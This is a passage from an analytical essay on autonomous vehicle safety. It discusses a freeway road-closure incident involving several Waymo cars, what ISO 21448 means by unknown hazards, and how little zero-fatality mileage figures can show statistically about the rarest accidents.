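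The closure was probably not an unknown hazard in the sense of ISO 21448, because road works are common and any engineer would include them in a list of freeway conditions. It seems more likely that the cars met a familiar kind of situation in a form they could not interpret. Several of them made the mistake, as one would expect of cars that share software, whereas human drivers misread closures individually.

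The mileage figure is good evidence against the claim that open use must lead to a large loss. City traffic contains more objects and people than anybody could list, yet on Waymo's figures its cars have done better there than human drivers. But the figure compares the cars with human drivers rather than with their own record in testing, so it cannot show whether the gap widened when they left the test track. It is also weak evidence about the rarest accidents. In the United States, about 1.2 people die in traffic for every 100 million miles driven, or roughly three in 270 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, the cars' true rate could be as high as 1.1 per 100 million miles at 95 percent confidence, which is hardly better than the human average.

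After the closure, Waymo could act without a complete account of what its cars had gotten wrong. It took freeways out of the domain and continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.
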